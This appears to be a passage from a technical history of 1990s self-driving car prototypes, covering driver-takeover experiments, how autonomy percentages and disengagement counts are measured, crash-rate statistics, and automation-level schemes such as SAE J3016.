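*Human Factors Aspects of the Transfer of Control* (Bloomfield, Buck and colleagues, 1995) describes the first two experiments, in which 60 drivers had to leave the automated lane. Of these, 36 were aged 25 to 34 and 24 were 65 or older. Each driver rode in the middle of a string of three automated cars at 65, 80 or 95 miles an hour. A message gave 60 seconds' notice of the exit. The driver then had to take control, move into the centre lane and leave the motorway.

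Drivers responded to the message after 13.4 seconds on average at 65 miles an hour and 10.2 seconds at 95. They were in no hurry because they had most of a minute left. After taking control, they slowed down in the automated lane for about 9 seconds at the lowest speed and 15 at the highest, which held up the car behind. Allowing for these delays, Bloomfield and colleagues estimated that the lane could carry about 2,088 cars an hour at 65 miles an hour but only 635 at 95. Even handovers that drivers managed calmly could therefore undermine traffic flow, one of the programme's aims.

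Some drivers did not change lanes safely. The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors In The Automated Highway System* (1995), a summary of the same experiments, gives rates from 1.4 per cent for collisions by younger drivers to 5.6 per cent for incursions by older drivers. In an incursion, a front wheel crossed a lane line but the driver did not complete the lane change. The same drivers had made identical lane changes in practice runs without a collision or incursion.

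Automation may not be the whole reason for the difference. Drivers who came from the 95-mile-an-hour lane were still travelling at about 70 when they moved over, although the speed limit was 55. The Federal Highway Administration suggested that this speed might help explain the accidents. A driver who has just travelled at 95 may find 70 slow, whether or not a computer was in control. But the automated highway would have put drivers in this position, so the design still carried the risk.

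A later experiment gave drivers control in the middle of a journey. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996) describes an 810-metre stretch, mostly a left-hand bend with a radius of 915 metres, where the system could not steer, could not control the speed, or could do neither. Sixty drivers, half of them aged 65 or older, each drove it four times at 80 or 95 miles an hour.

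A message announced the problem 20 seconds ahead, and a command with a countdown followed 3 seconds before the system gave up control. Half the drivers could take control as soon as they heard the message, while the other half had to wait until the countdown ended. Some drivers did not use the extra time. Of the 30 who could act early, 11 waited for the command in at least one run, and these 11 did so in 35 of their 44 runs.

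The drivers who had to steer drifted to the outside of the bend, as the car did in the ARGO example. The table gives the sideways drift around the bend.

| Who steered | Who controlled the speed | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|
| System | Driver | 0.16 m to the left |
| Driver | System | 0.66 m to the right |
| Driver | Driver | 0.77 m to the right |

When drivers controlled both steering and speed, the right side of the car ended up an average of about 10 centimetres from the edge of a 3.7-metre lane, so some drivers must have crossed the line. The report recommended warning drivers that they might overshoot, encouraging them to slow down, and keeping the lanes at their normal width, although designers had hoped to make automated lanes narrower.

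These drivers had 20 seconds' notice, much more than ARGO's driver could have expected at the end of an overtaking manoeuvre. But the experiment is weaker evidence against handovers than it looks, because it compared the drivers with the automatic system and not with people who had been driving all along and came to the same bend at the same speed. People may drift outwards on a fast bend in a simulator even without a handover. The large drift shows that a lane has to leave room for human steering, but not how much of the drift came from the handover.

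In all of these experiments the system alerted the driver to the problem. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'*, answered critics of their simulator experiment, in which the automated highway system failed to detect a problem. Drivers had to notice it themselves and take over speed control, or the car would close to within 10 centimetres of the vehicle in front. Only half the participants took over.

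### How long people take

Researchers usually measure a handover by its takeover time, but they define the term in different ways. *Research on Takeover Safety* uses it for the interval between the driver's takeover and the collision. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review that criticizes this inconsistency, counts from the car's request to the start of manual driving.

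*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. It measured take-over time from the stimulus, either a request from the car or a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

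The most useful result is that people take longer to take over when they have more time, which a single mean doesn't show. The 19.79 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automatic system can no longer cope. Zhang and colleagues also quote a 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found the following averages for the most common time budgets.

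| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers used roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the time budget in each case. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do it quickly. A designer cannot assume that a driver will need 2.72 seconds in every situation and then be ready to drive.

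Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over than drivers with free hands. In the few studies that compared them directly, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner after an audible request than after one that was only visible. Drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were a second faster the next time. Age had no consistent effect.

In experiments that tested drivers both with and without a request to take over, the request made them 0.58 seconds faster. Across all the studies, however, drivers with a request were slower on average, at 2.75 seconds compared with 2.40. This is probably because researchers tend to leave out the request in certain kinds of experiment, such as tests of cars whose driver has to keep watching the road. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more trustworthy here.

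These figures are discouraging for ARGO's 1.6 seconds, but not conclusive. The average time in the most urgent situations, 2.25 seconds, is too long, but the average for a 3-second budget, 1.14 seconds, would be just short enough. ARGO's driver also had the advantage of working the pedals and having to watch the traffic, while the participants in these studies had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

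Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual takeover times could be much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers. In the 2019 data, the average and the spread of takeover times rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. Anything that slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, is therefore likely to delay the slowest drivers even more.

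### Touching the controls and driving well

A driver can put a hand on the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. Researchers therefore distinguish between when the driver looks up, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first steers or brakes. Drivers take longer still to drive well. In the Iowa bend experiment, they had control of the steering by the end of the countdown but still drifted towards the edge of the lane.

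Newer studies focus more on this later period. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) summarises earlier findings that takeover time alone does not measure safety, because mental load and the driver's understanding of the situation also affect the result. Other measures include how hard the driver steers and brakes and the remaining distance to the obstacle.

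The same work points out that takeover time cannot be measured in many real cases. When a driver sees a problem and takes over without a warning, there is no request to count from. This was the case with ARGO at roadworks. The 2026 analysis measures how long before the logged end of automatic driving the driver first acted. This shows the order of the driver's actions but not when the driver noticed the hazard.

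*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) examines the first seconds after the driver resumes control, when the risk is higher and the driver's state of mind changes quickly. The study measured pedal and steering wheel movements in a full-scale simulator with 41 people from a local university. They were 23 years old on average, had slept normally and had avoided alcohol. They are probably a best case, and a driver who has been on the road for hours after work may do much worse.

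Researchers also try to separate the effects of mental distraction from those of a difficult road. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), each participant faced different hazards with and without extra tasks. One task was to listen to a series of items and compare each with the one two before it, which occupies memory but leaves the eyes and hands free. At a set point on the simulated road, a voice told the participant to take control. Using the same people in every condition keeps differences between drivers out of the comparison. This matters because takeover times may vary between people even when they are doing the same task, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*.

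Caltrans, California's transport department, published a study that compared takeovers with ordinary manual driving in a virtual-reality simulator and found no clear difference in driver performance. The Iowa bend experiment lacked this comparison. The Caltrans experiment may have been unable to detect a difference, and a virtual-reality simulator is a limited stand-in for a moving car. Still, the study is a good reason not to blame every bad takeover on automation.

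### Can an inattentive driver take over safely?

Researchers disagree about whether a car should hand control to a driver who has not been watching. According to *Engaging with highly automated driving* (Louw, Merat and Jamson, 2014), some researchers want designers to keep drivers engaged so that they are ready when the automatic system reaches its limits, while others argue that drivers should not be expected to watch the road continuously.

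Most early prototypes kept the driver engaged, whether or not their designers intended this. ARGO's driver worked the pedals, and VaMP's had to start each lane change. The weakness of this approach is that drivers have less to do as the car improves. Psychologists' research on vigilance and Google's trial with its employees both suggest that drivers' attention then fades.

The other position allows the driver to stop watching but requires the car to give enough notice before the driver must take over. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* reports "considerable debate" about how much notice is enough, mentions earlier experiments with 5 to 8 seconds, and settles on 7. Of the reviews Zhang and colleagues discuss, one considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

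*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) looks for a time budget that adapts to the driver. In its experiment, participants did a memory task while travelling on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h, and were asked to take over 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. The request came at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after automatic driving began, so participants could not predict it exactly, but they knew it would come within a minute. A motorist whose car has needed no help for months does not expect a request, so takeover times from such experiments are probably too optimistic.

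Even if 7 seconds' warning is enough for a distracted driver, the car has to detect the problem that early. At 100 km/h it travels 194 metres in 7 seconds. VaMP's cameras covered about 100 metres, or 3.6 seconds at that speed. ARGO could not reliably detect obstacles beyond 50 metres, which is 2 seconds at 90 km/h. Neither car could have given the driver enough warning of a stationary queue. Better sensors extend the range, but they do not help when a vehicle ahead suddenly changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, or when the sensors fail.

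A car can more easily warn its driver in advance when the problem has a fixed location. With an accurate map, ARGO could have warned its driver of the tunnels near Vicenza minutes before reaching them. A map can also provide early warning of motorway exits and, if it is kept up to date, roadworks. In these cases the car can also check that the driver has taken over before it gives up control. The evidence supports this kind of handover fairly well, although the drift in the Iowa experiment suggests doing it on a straight stretch of road.

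The evidence does not support relying on an inattentive driver to handle sudden failures. If 99 drivers in 100 responded in time and a large fleet of cars needed 10,000 urgent takeovers a day, 100 takeovers a day would still fail. Practice, loud warnings and a ban on handheld phones would lower that number, but not to zero, because some drivers will always be asleep or ill.

The car therefore needs something safe to do when nobody responds. It could keep steering while it slows down, as the Ford pickup in DARPA's 2007 contest did during a normal stop. If there is a hard shoulder, it could pull onto it. A driver who responded slowly would then delay the journey instead of causing a crash. But the car would begin such a stop only after detecting that something was wrong, so this approach would not have helped when ARGO followed the exit line.

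## Measuring how far a car drove itself

Each handover to the driver ended a stretch of automatic driving. After a long trip, a research team added up these stretches and published summary figures, such as the share of the trip driven automatically, which was 98.2 per cent for Navlab 5, about 95 per cent for VaMP and about 94 per cent for ARGO. These percentages are not directly comparable because the teams counted different things over different distances.

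### What the figures count

The autonomy percentage is the share of a trip's distance that the car drove in automatic mode, which each team defined for itself. For Navlab 5 and ARGO, automatic mode meant that the computer steered, while for VaMP the computer also accelerated and braked. Teams also chose whether to divide by the distance of the whole trip or only the distance on roads where they tried automatic driving.

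The longest automatic stretch is the greatest distance the car covered in automatic mode without a break. It depends on a single good run, and a team that drives more miles has more chances to get one. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) reported Carnegie Mellon's record at the time, 21.2 miles (34 km) at up to 55 miles an hour, for a steering network he had trained on two miles of highway.

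The distance between resets is the distance driven automatically divided by the number of resets. A reset is a restart of the automatic system, by the computer or a person, after it loses track of the road. The distance between interventions is the same automatic distance divided by the number of unplanned human takeovers. The two results can differ a lot, because a computer can lose the lane and find it again before the driver touches anything, and a nervous driver can take over from a computer that is working properly.

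In all three cases, the team that built the car also measured how far it drove itself. After ARGO's tour, Broggi and colleagues calculated their percentages from more than 1,200 megabytes of the car's logs. The Munich group made the drive to Odense to collect statistics. Navlab 5's researchers wanted data for improving RALPH, but also wanted to show that automatic driving on highways was practical. A test should include some roads the car can't handle, which a team giving a demonstration has reason to avoid.

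### Navlab 5's 98.2 per cent

According to Crowe, Navlab 5 steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent. Carnegie Mellon University rounds these figures to 2,800 of 2,850. The researchers steered for the other 52 miles or so, partly because of the unmarked new roads and low sun described earlier. Before the trip, Pomerleau had been fairly confident that RALPH would work more than 90 per cent of the time.

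The figure covers only steering. People worked the pedals for all 2,849 miles, so the computer never had full control of the car. If steering and speed control each count as half of the driving, the computer did 49 per cent of it. That weighting is arbitrary, but no more so than counting steering as all of the driving.

Later accounts have made this division of control less clear. *Making Bertha See* (Franke, 2013) describes Navlab 5 as having radar-based cruise control and an "autonomy rate" of 98.2 per cent, which makes it look like a slightly better VaMP. Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!* is more reliable here, because the university's own researchers operated the pedals. Dyna-Vision describes the division of control correctly but gives the distance as more than 5,000 km, when the drive was 2,849 miles (4,585 km).

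Accounts also disagree about where the trip began. Crowe's summary and Carnegie Mellon give Pittsburgh as the start, Franke gives Washington, and *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) describes a coast-to-coast drive. The mileage is probably for the route from Pittsburgh to San Diego, because Crowe lists the two together. It leaves out the drive on to Los Angeles, which the researchers made after the tour officially ended.

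In 2015, twenty years after Navlab 5's trip, the parts maker Delphi sent an Audi with radar, cameras and laser sensors from San Francisco to New York. The car drove itself for 99 per cent of the 3,400 miles, less than one percentage point more than Navlab 5 had steered. The percentage had little room to rise from 98, and it does not show that the computer had taken over more of the work.

Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* mentions two interventions, one in a construction zone and one when the Audi would not move into a busy left lane. That would be one intervention every 1,700 miles. But if people drove 1 per cent of the trip by hand, they drove 34 miles, which is a lot for two interventions. Delphi's drivers probably also drove at times that nobody counted as interventions, for example in towns or at planned stops.

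### VaMP's 95 per cent and its 9 kilometres

According to Dickmanns, VaMP drove more than 1,600 km in automatic mode in November 1995, about 95 per cent of "the distance tried". Franke puts the journey from Munich to Odense and back at about 1,750 km, and the most exact figure in circulation is 1,758 km. Ninety-five per cent of that is 1,670 km, which agrees with Dickmanns's figure and leaves about 88 km driven by a person.

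The phrase "distance tried" suggests that the team divided by less than the whole journey, and the geography supports this. Munich and Odense are about 810 km apart in a straight line, so 1,758 km would be only 8 per cent longer than the straight line there and back. Roads are rarely so direct, and the usual route through Hamburg is probably more than 2,000 km for the round trip. The team may therefore have left out roads on which it never switched on the automatic system. If the whole trip was 2,100 km, the automatic share was about 80 per cent. This is an inference from geography, but it shows how much the choice of total distance can change the automatic share.

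Accounts of the trip also often cite an average of 9 km, which some describe as the distance between resets and others as the distance between human interventions. They cannot both be right, because VaMP could restart its automatic driving by itself, and according to the accounts that mention resets, the computer did more than half of them. Dickmanns confirms that automatic resets often restored automatic driving on ordinary stretches of road, but he does not resolve the discrepancy.

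If the 9 km is the distance between resets, the trip had about 186 resets (1,670 / 9). The computer did more than half of them, so people did fewer than 93, on average more than 18 km apart. Reading the 9 km as the distance between human interventions therefore understates VaMP's independence by more than half. The 18 km is slightly uncertain because the team may have counted only resets. That would leave out takeovers that didn't follow a failure, possibly including the safety driver's takeover at 180 km/h.

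Neither count includes the driver's routine inputs, such as changes to the desired speed or the signals that started more than 400 lane changes, about one every 4 km. During a stretch "without human intervention", then, nobody took back the controls, but the driver was still directing the car.

VaMP's longest stretch was about 158 km, and Dyna-Vision lists five stretches of more than 100 km. With an average stretch of 18 km, five is far more than would be expected if the interruptions came at random. The chance of any one stretch exceeding 100 km would then be e^(−100/18), or about 1 in 260, so most likely none of the 93 stretches would have been that long.

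The interruptions must have clustered at roadworks, where, according to Dickmanns, the yellow lines confused the system and an automatic reset only led to another failure. On clear motorway the car could run for more than an hour. An average of 9 or 18 km mixes the two kinds of road and describes neither well. The same car would have had a much worse average on a route with twice as many roadworks.

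### ARGO's two sets of totals

ARGO's 1998 tour has the least consistent figures of the three. A University of Parma leaflet gives the route as about 2,000 km and the distance driven in automatic mode as about 1,950 km, or about 94 per cent, but 1,950 is 97.5 per cent of 2,000. In their introduction, Broggi and colleagues claim more than 2,000 km of automatic driving, apparently by counting the whole journey.

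The University of Parma's *Statistical analysis of the tour* gives figures for each stage, which Broggi and colleagues also published. The table adds the distance driven by hand, calculated by assuming that each percentage is a share of distance.

| Stage | Distance | Automatic | Driven by hand | Longest automatic stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parma to Turin | 245 km | 93.3% | 16 km | 23.4 km |
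| Turin to Pavia | 175 km | 85.1% | 26 km | 42.2 km |
| Pavia to Ferrara | 340 km | 86.4% | 46 km | 54.3 km |
| Ferrara to Ancona | 260 km | 91.1% | 23 km | 15.1 km |
| Ancona to Rome | 365 km | 91.0% | 33 km | 20.8 km |
| Rome to Florence | 280 km | 95.4% | 13 km | 30.6 km |
| Florence to Parma | 195 km | 95.1% | 10 km | 25.9 km |
| Whole tour | 1,860 km | 91.0% | 167 km | 54.3 km |

The stages add up to 1,693 km of automatic driving out of 1,860 km, or 91.0 per cent. The leaflet's figures of 1,950 km driven automatically and 94 per cent imply a longer trip of about 2,074 km. The stage distances all end in 0 or 5, so they are probably rounded route lengths, and the car may well have driven farther. But extra distance cannot explain the higher percentage, because the leaflet's figures leave only about 124 km driven by hand, and the stages in the table already include 167 km.

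The difference may be because the leaflet leaves out manual driving at toll stations and in queues. Leaving out 59 km of such driving would raise the figure from 91 to 94 per cent.

The table may instead give shares of time. The car drove slowly at toll stations and in queues, so manual driving took up a larger share of the time than of the distance. ARGO averaged about 88 km/h in automatic mode. If it averaged 57 km/h under manual control, driving automatically for 91 per cent of the time would cover 94 per cent of the distance. Both explanations are guesses, but the 91 per cent is still the better figure to quote because a reader can check it stage by stage.

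The two stages with the lowest percentages of automatic driving, Turin to Pavia and Pavia to Ferrara, also had the two longest automatic stretches. Heavy traffic on the ring roads of Turin and Milan, mentioned in the university's analysis, probably prevented automatic driving for many kilometres in a few long blocks. Away from the cities, the car could run undisturbed on the motorways of the plain.

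Tunnels and worn lane markings interrupted automatic driving often but briefly, so they shortened the longest automatic stretches without much reducing the total distance driven automatically. The road between Florence and Bologna had many tunnels and some stretches with no markings. The car still drove itself for 95.1 per cent of the stage that included this road, but the longest automatic stretch was only 25.9 km. Between Ferrara and Ancona, where the markings were worn or missing in places, no automatic stretch was longer than 15.1 km.

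The next table puts the recalculated figures for the three trips side by side, in kilometres.

| | Navlab 5, 1995 | VaMP, 1995 | ARGO, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls worked in automatic mode | Steering | Steering, throttle, brake | Steering |
| Distance counted | 4,585 km | 1,758 km | 1,860 km |
| Autonomy percentage | 98.2% | About 95% | 91.0% |
| Distance outside automatic mode | 84 km | About 88 km | 167 km |
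| Share with all controls automatic | 0% | About 95% | 0% |

The ranking of the three cars depends on the measure. Navlab 5 has the highest autonomy percentage, but VaMP is the only one that drove any distance with both steering and speed under automatic control. ARGO has the lowest percentage, but its team published enough detail to show that its route included toll stations and queues.

### What a trip without a crash shows

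None of the accounts of these trips mentions a crash, but how much this shows about a car's safety depends on how far it drove. If a car crashes at random, at an average rate of r crashes per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a crash is e^(−rn). This chance shrinks as either the rate or the distance grows, so a longer trip without a crash is stronger evidence against a high crash rate.

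Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the crash rate r at the value that would give the car only a 5 per cent chance of driving n miles without a crash. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so r ≈ 3/n. After n miles without a crash, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the car crashes at an average rate of at most about 3 times every n miles. Confidence here means that if the true rate were any higher, a crash-free trip of that length would happen less than one time in 20.

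For Navlab 5's 2,849 miles, the limit is 3/2,849, or one crash every 950 miles. That is a weak guarantee, since a motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would crash about once a month at that rate. For VaMP's shorter trip the limit is one crash every 586 km (364 miles), and for ARGO's it is one every 620 km (385 miles). A single crash during Navlab 5's trip would have changed its limit only to about one every 600 miles.

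A single trip without a crash also cannot show that a car drives safely. If Navlab 5 crashed on average once every 10,000 miles, it would still have had a 75 per cent chance of crossing the country without a crash. American drivers in 2013 had about one police-reported crash every 526,000 miles. Navlab 5's trip is compatible even with a car that crashes 500 times as often as they did.

In 2016 the research institute RAND applied the same reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Navlab 5's whole trip was about 1/96,000 of the 275 million miles.

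The 3/n rule overstates what the prototypes' trips show about the computer, because it limits the crash rate of the computer together with a safety driver who was ready to prevent crashes. Suppose the driver would have caught 95 of every 100 mistakes that would otherwise have led to a crash. Navlab 5's 2,849 miles would then test the computer only as much as 142 miles without a driver, and the upper limit on its rate of dangerous mistakes would rise from one every 950 miles to one every 47. The share of mistakes that the drivers caught is unknown, so the trips alone give no firm limit for the computer.

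Supervision also affects which stretches of road count as driven automatically. When a driver takes over at roadworks, the automatic miles exclude the part of the road the car would have handled worst, so they are easier than the route as a whole. Navlab 5's trip did not test automatic braking.

The formula also assumes a constant crash rate, which can be far from true, as VaMP's clustered interruptions show. Thousands of miles of motorway driving in July are a poor basis for predicting how a car will perform on a city street or in a snowstorm.

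Interventions are more useful evidence than the absence of crashes because they happen often enough to count. VaMP's trip had no reported crash but perhaps 90 human resets. Using these to measure safety requires judging what would have happened each time if the driver had done nothing. None of the published accounts of the three trips includes these judgments. ARGO's team came closest, with images that the car's computer had saved at difficult moments.

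### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test automated cars on the state's roads to report their disengagements, its term for interventions, and makes the counts public. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger et al., 2026) reviews studies of these reports, which cover 2014 to 2024. One of the studies found rates ranging from one disengagement every 5,000 miles to three per mile.

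The 15,000-fold difference probably reflects the choice of test roads as well as the quality of the cars. Companies choose their own roads, and the ARGO stages show how much a route can change the result for a single car. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will report fewer disengagements than one that tests the same car in a city centre at rush hour.

Seegert and colleagues list three common criticisms of the reports: companies report inconsistently, the legal definition of a disengagement is ambiguous, and the reports contain too little technical detail. The companies' software is also secret, so outsiders cannot trace a disengagement to its cause.

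The original definition was ambiguous. It covered takeovers after a detected failure of the technology and takeovers required for safe operation, and companies could interpret the second category differently. If a driver took over because a cyclist seemed too close, one company might report it, while another might replay the scene on a computer, decide that the car would have passed safely, and not report it. VaMP's takeover at 180 km/h would have been just as hard to classify.

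A low disengagement count can also mean that the driver was not watching. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's car drove for about 19 minutes without a disengagement while its operator often looked down. A company can also lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure is safer as a tool for engineers, who want to find every failure, than as a public ranking, where each failure hurts a company's reputation.

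Seegert and colleagues describe the reports as still annual in early 2026. For their own test, they used a broad definition of disengagement drawn from the state's regulations. It covers any unplanned event in which a safety driver or remote operator takes manual control to change the car's steering or speed. If a car stops safely behind a parked van and cannot find a way past, a person driving it around the van counts as a disengagement.

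### A field test with an open-source car

In September 2025, Seegert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested a Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Over four days the van made 26 rides on a 9.9 km suburban route with 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts and a short stretch of motorway. A safety driver could take over at any time, a software operator watched the program, and a remote operator could end automatic driving or guide the van. The van covered 236 km in automatic mode with 30 disengagements, an average of one every 7.9 km.

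The team then had an expert review the recorded data from each disengagement and judge what would probably have happened without it, an analysis missing from the accounts of the 1990s trips. The classes were a likely accident, a misbehaviour from which the van would have recovered, a breach of traffic rules, a safe stop after which the van could not continue, and an unnecessary takeover.

Six of the 30 disengagements were unnecessary. In five of these, the van was approaching an object it had already detected, but the safety driver probably doubted that it had. In eight others, the van could not continue, six times because vehicles were standing in its lane. The remote operator resolved five of the 30. Another three disengagements prevented the van from breaking traffic rules at red lights that the computer had read as green or off.

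By the team's descriptions, about 13 of the 30 involved real or possible danger. In eight of these, the computer lost track of an object that was still there. In one of the eight, the object was a bus in front of the van, and the planning program began to accelerate the van into the space the bus occupied. In two other cases, the connection between the computer and the van failed during a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

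| Disengagements counted | Number | Average distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 7.9 km |
| Leaving out unnecessary takeovers | 24 | 9.8 km |
| Only those with real or possible danger | About 13 | About 18 km |

The same rides can therefore yield an average of 8 km or 18 km, depending on the definition. The 8 km average is based on 30 events, so if these occur at random, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5.5 and 12 km. The classes also depend on one expert's judgement, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that they are subjective. They left out two more rides because they knew the van's laser-based object detection was not working. This is reasonable for studying the software, but it also raises the average.

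The van also shows that a car can score a high percentage and still need help often. The 26 rides could have covered at most 257 km, so the van drove at least 92 per cent of the route in automatic mode, slightly more than ARGO on its tour, but it still needed help every 8 km. It passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7 per cent) without a disengagement. The route had 13 lights, so at that rate a car would fail at one or more of them on about one ride in seven.

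By distance, VaMP appears to have done more than twice as well 30 years before the van, with human resets more than 18 km apart. However, VaMP drove on motorways without traffic lights, while most of the van's route was city streets. The two cars also needed human help about equally often when measured by time. The van's safety driver and remote operator had to step in 4.8 times per hour of automatic driving. At 100 km/h, VaMP covered 18 km in 11 minutes, which would mean up to 5.5 human resets an hour.

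## Classifying the prototypes by level of automation

A level of automation classifies a car by which parts of the driving task the machine performs and who must step in when it fails. An autonomy percentage leaves out what the driver had to do while the car was in automatic mode. The teams that built the prototypes had no common set of levels for cars, so they made up their own categories. The levels that people now give these cars are later judgements.

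### The teams' own categories

ARGO's control panel offered manual, supervised and automatic driving, but the team's documents describe the first two differently. Broggi and colleagues write that the system only monitors and logs the driver's actions in manual driving, and warns of danger with sounds and lights in supervised driving. According to the ARGO Project's web page, the system gives these warnings even in manual driving, and in supervised driving it also takes control of the car to keep it safe. The ARGO Project's leaflet, *The Project*, also describes the system taking control in supervised driving.

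The web page is more likely to be right. Broggi and colleagues mention elsewhere in the same paper that the system could warn the driver "or even take control", but none of the modes they list covers this. The team's account of the 1998 tour also describes the computer taking over in supervised driving. Taking control can only have meant steering, because ARGO's computer could not work the pedals. It could have steered a drifting car back into its lane but not braked for a queue.

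The controller of Carnegie Mellon's first Navlab, a van, worked with both a computer and a human operator to provide what Dowling and colleagues called "varying degrees of autonomy". A person could drive the van, send it commands from the console, or leave the path to the planning computer.

In *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles*, Dickmanns, working in Munich, sorted the future uses of computer vision into three groups: keeping track of traffic rules and navigation, monitoring, and "partly or fully autonomous control". These groups resemble the three stages Flory had proposed in 1960.

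All these categories describe what the equipment does. They leave open who has to notice when it goes wrong.

### Scales for sharing a decision

Engineers had already drawn up finer scales for other machines. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater machines. It describes ten levels of sharing a job between a person and a computer, which the table paraphrases.

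| Level | How the human and the computer share the job |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the computer a job to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer carries out its choice if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer tells the human its choice in time for the human to stop it |
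| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

VaMP's lane changes near Paris in 1994 were at level 5, because the computer changed lanes only with the safety driver's approval. On the drive to Odense in 1995 they were at level 1, because the safety driver decided on each one and the computer only carried it out.

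Level 6 would have needed only a small change to the 1994 software, so that the computer announced each lane change and made it unless the driver cancelled. The effect on safety could have been large, because an inattentive driver blocks a lane change at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale rates one decision at a time, so no single number describes VaMP as a whole. While VaMP waited for permission to change lanes, it adjusted its distance from the vehicle ahead without asking, which is level 7 or higher.

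*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function has its own scale from low to high automation. The next table applies a simplified version of this model to some of the early equipment, showing only who or what performed each function.

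| Equipment | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA's steering meter, Nebraska, 1957 | Machine | Machine | Human | Human |
| RALPH as a lane-departure warning | Machine | Machine | Human | Human |
| RALPH steering Navlab 5 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| VaMP's lane changes, 1994 | Both | Both | Machine proposed, human approved | Machine |
| VaMP's lane changes, 1995 | Mostly human | Mostly human | Human | Machine |

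RCA's meter and the RALPH warning divide the work in the same way, although RALPH came almost 40 years later and needed no cable. The four columns also show that VaMP lost most of its sensing for lane changes between 1994 and 1995 but kept all of the steering, a change that the ten levels do not show.

Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge any division of control first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. The scales that governments and engineers later wrote for cars do not include these criteria.

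### The German and American schemes

In 2012 a project group of the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published five classes of automation in a study of how automation would fit into traffic law. In the lowest class, the driver does everything. In an assisted car, the system either steers or controls the speed. A partly automated car does both, but its driver must watch all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. The driver of a highly automated car may stop watching but must take over on request, with enough time to do so. A fully automated car brings itself to a safe state if the driver does not respond to the request.

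The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own scale, Levels 0 to 4, in May 2013. Level 1 included electronic stability control, which briefly brakes individual wheels when the car skids. Level 4 was for a car that could drive itself for an entire trip without anyone available to take over. The American scheme had no obvious place for a car that could drive without such a person on motorways but nowhere else. The German scheme had a class for that car, but none for one that could drive itself everywhere.

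SAE International, an association of engineers, based its scheme largely on the German one. Its standard J3016, first issued in January 2014, renamed the levels, expanded the set of definitions, and added a sixth level for a car that can drive everywhere. NHTSA replaced its own levels with SAE's in 2016.

### How SAE assigns a level

The current edition of J3016 is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its levels divide up what engineers call the dynamic driving task. This consists of steering, speed control, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel. Five questions give the level:

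1. Does the system steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also provide the fallback when something goes wrong? If a person has to, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only under certain conditions? If so, it is Level 4, and if not, it is Level 5.

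The questions apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

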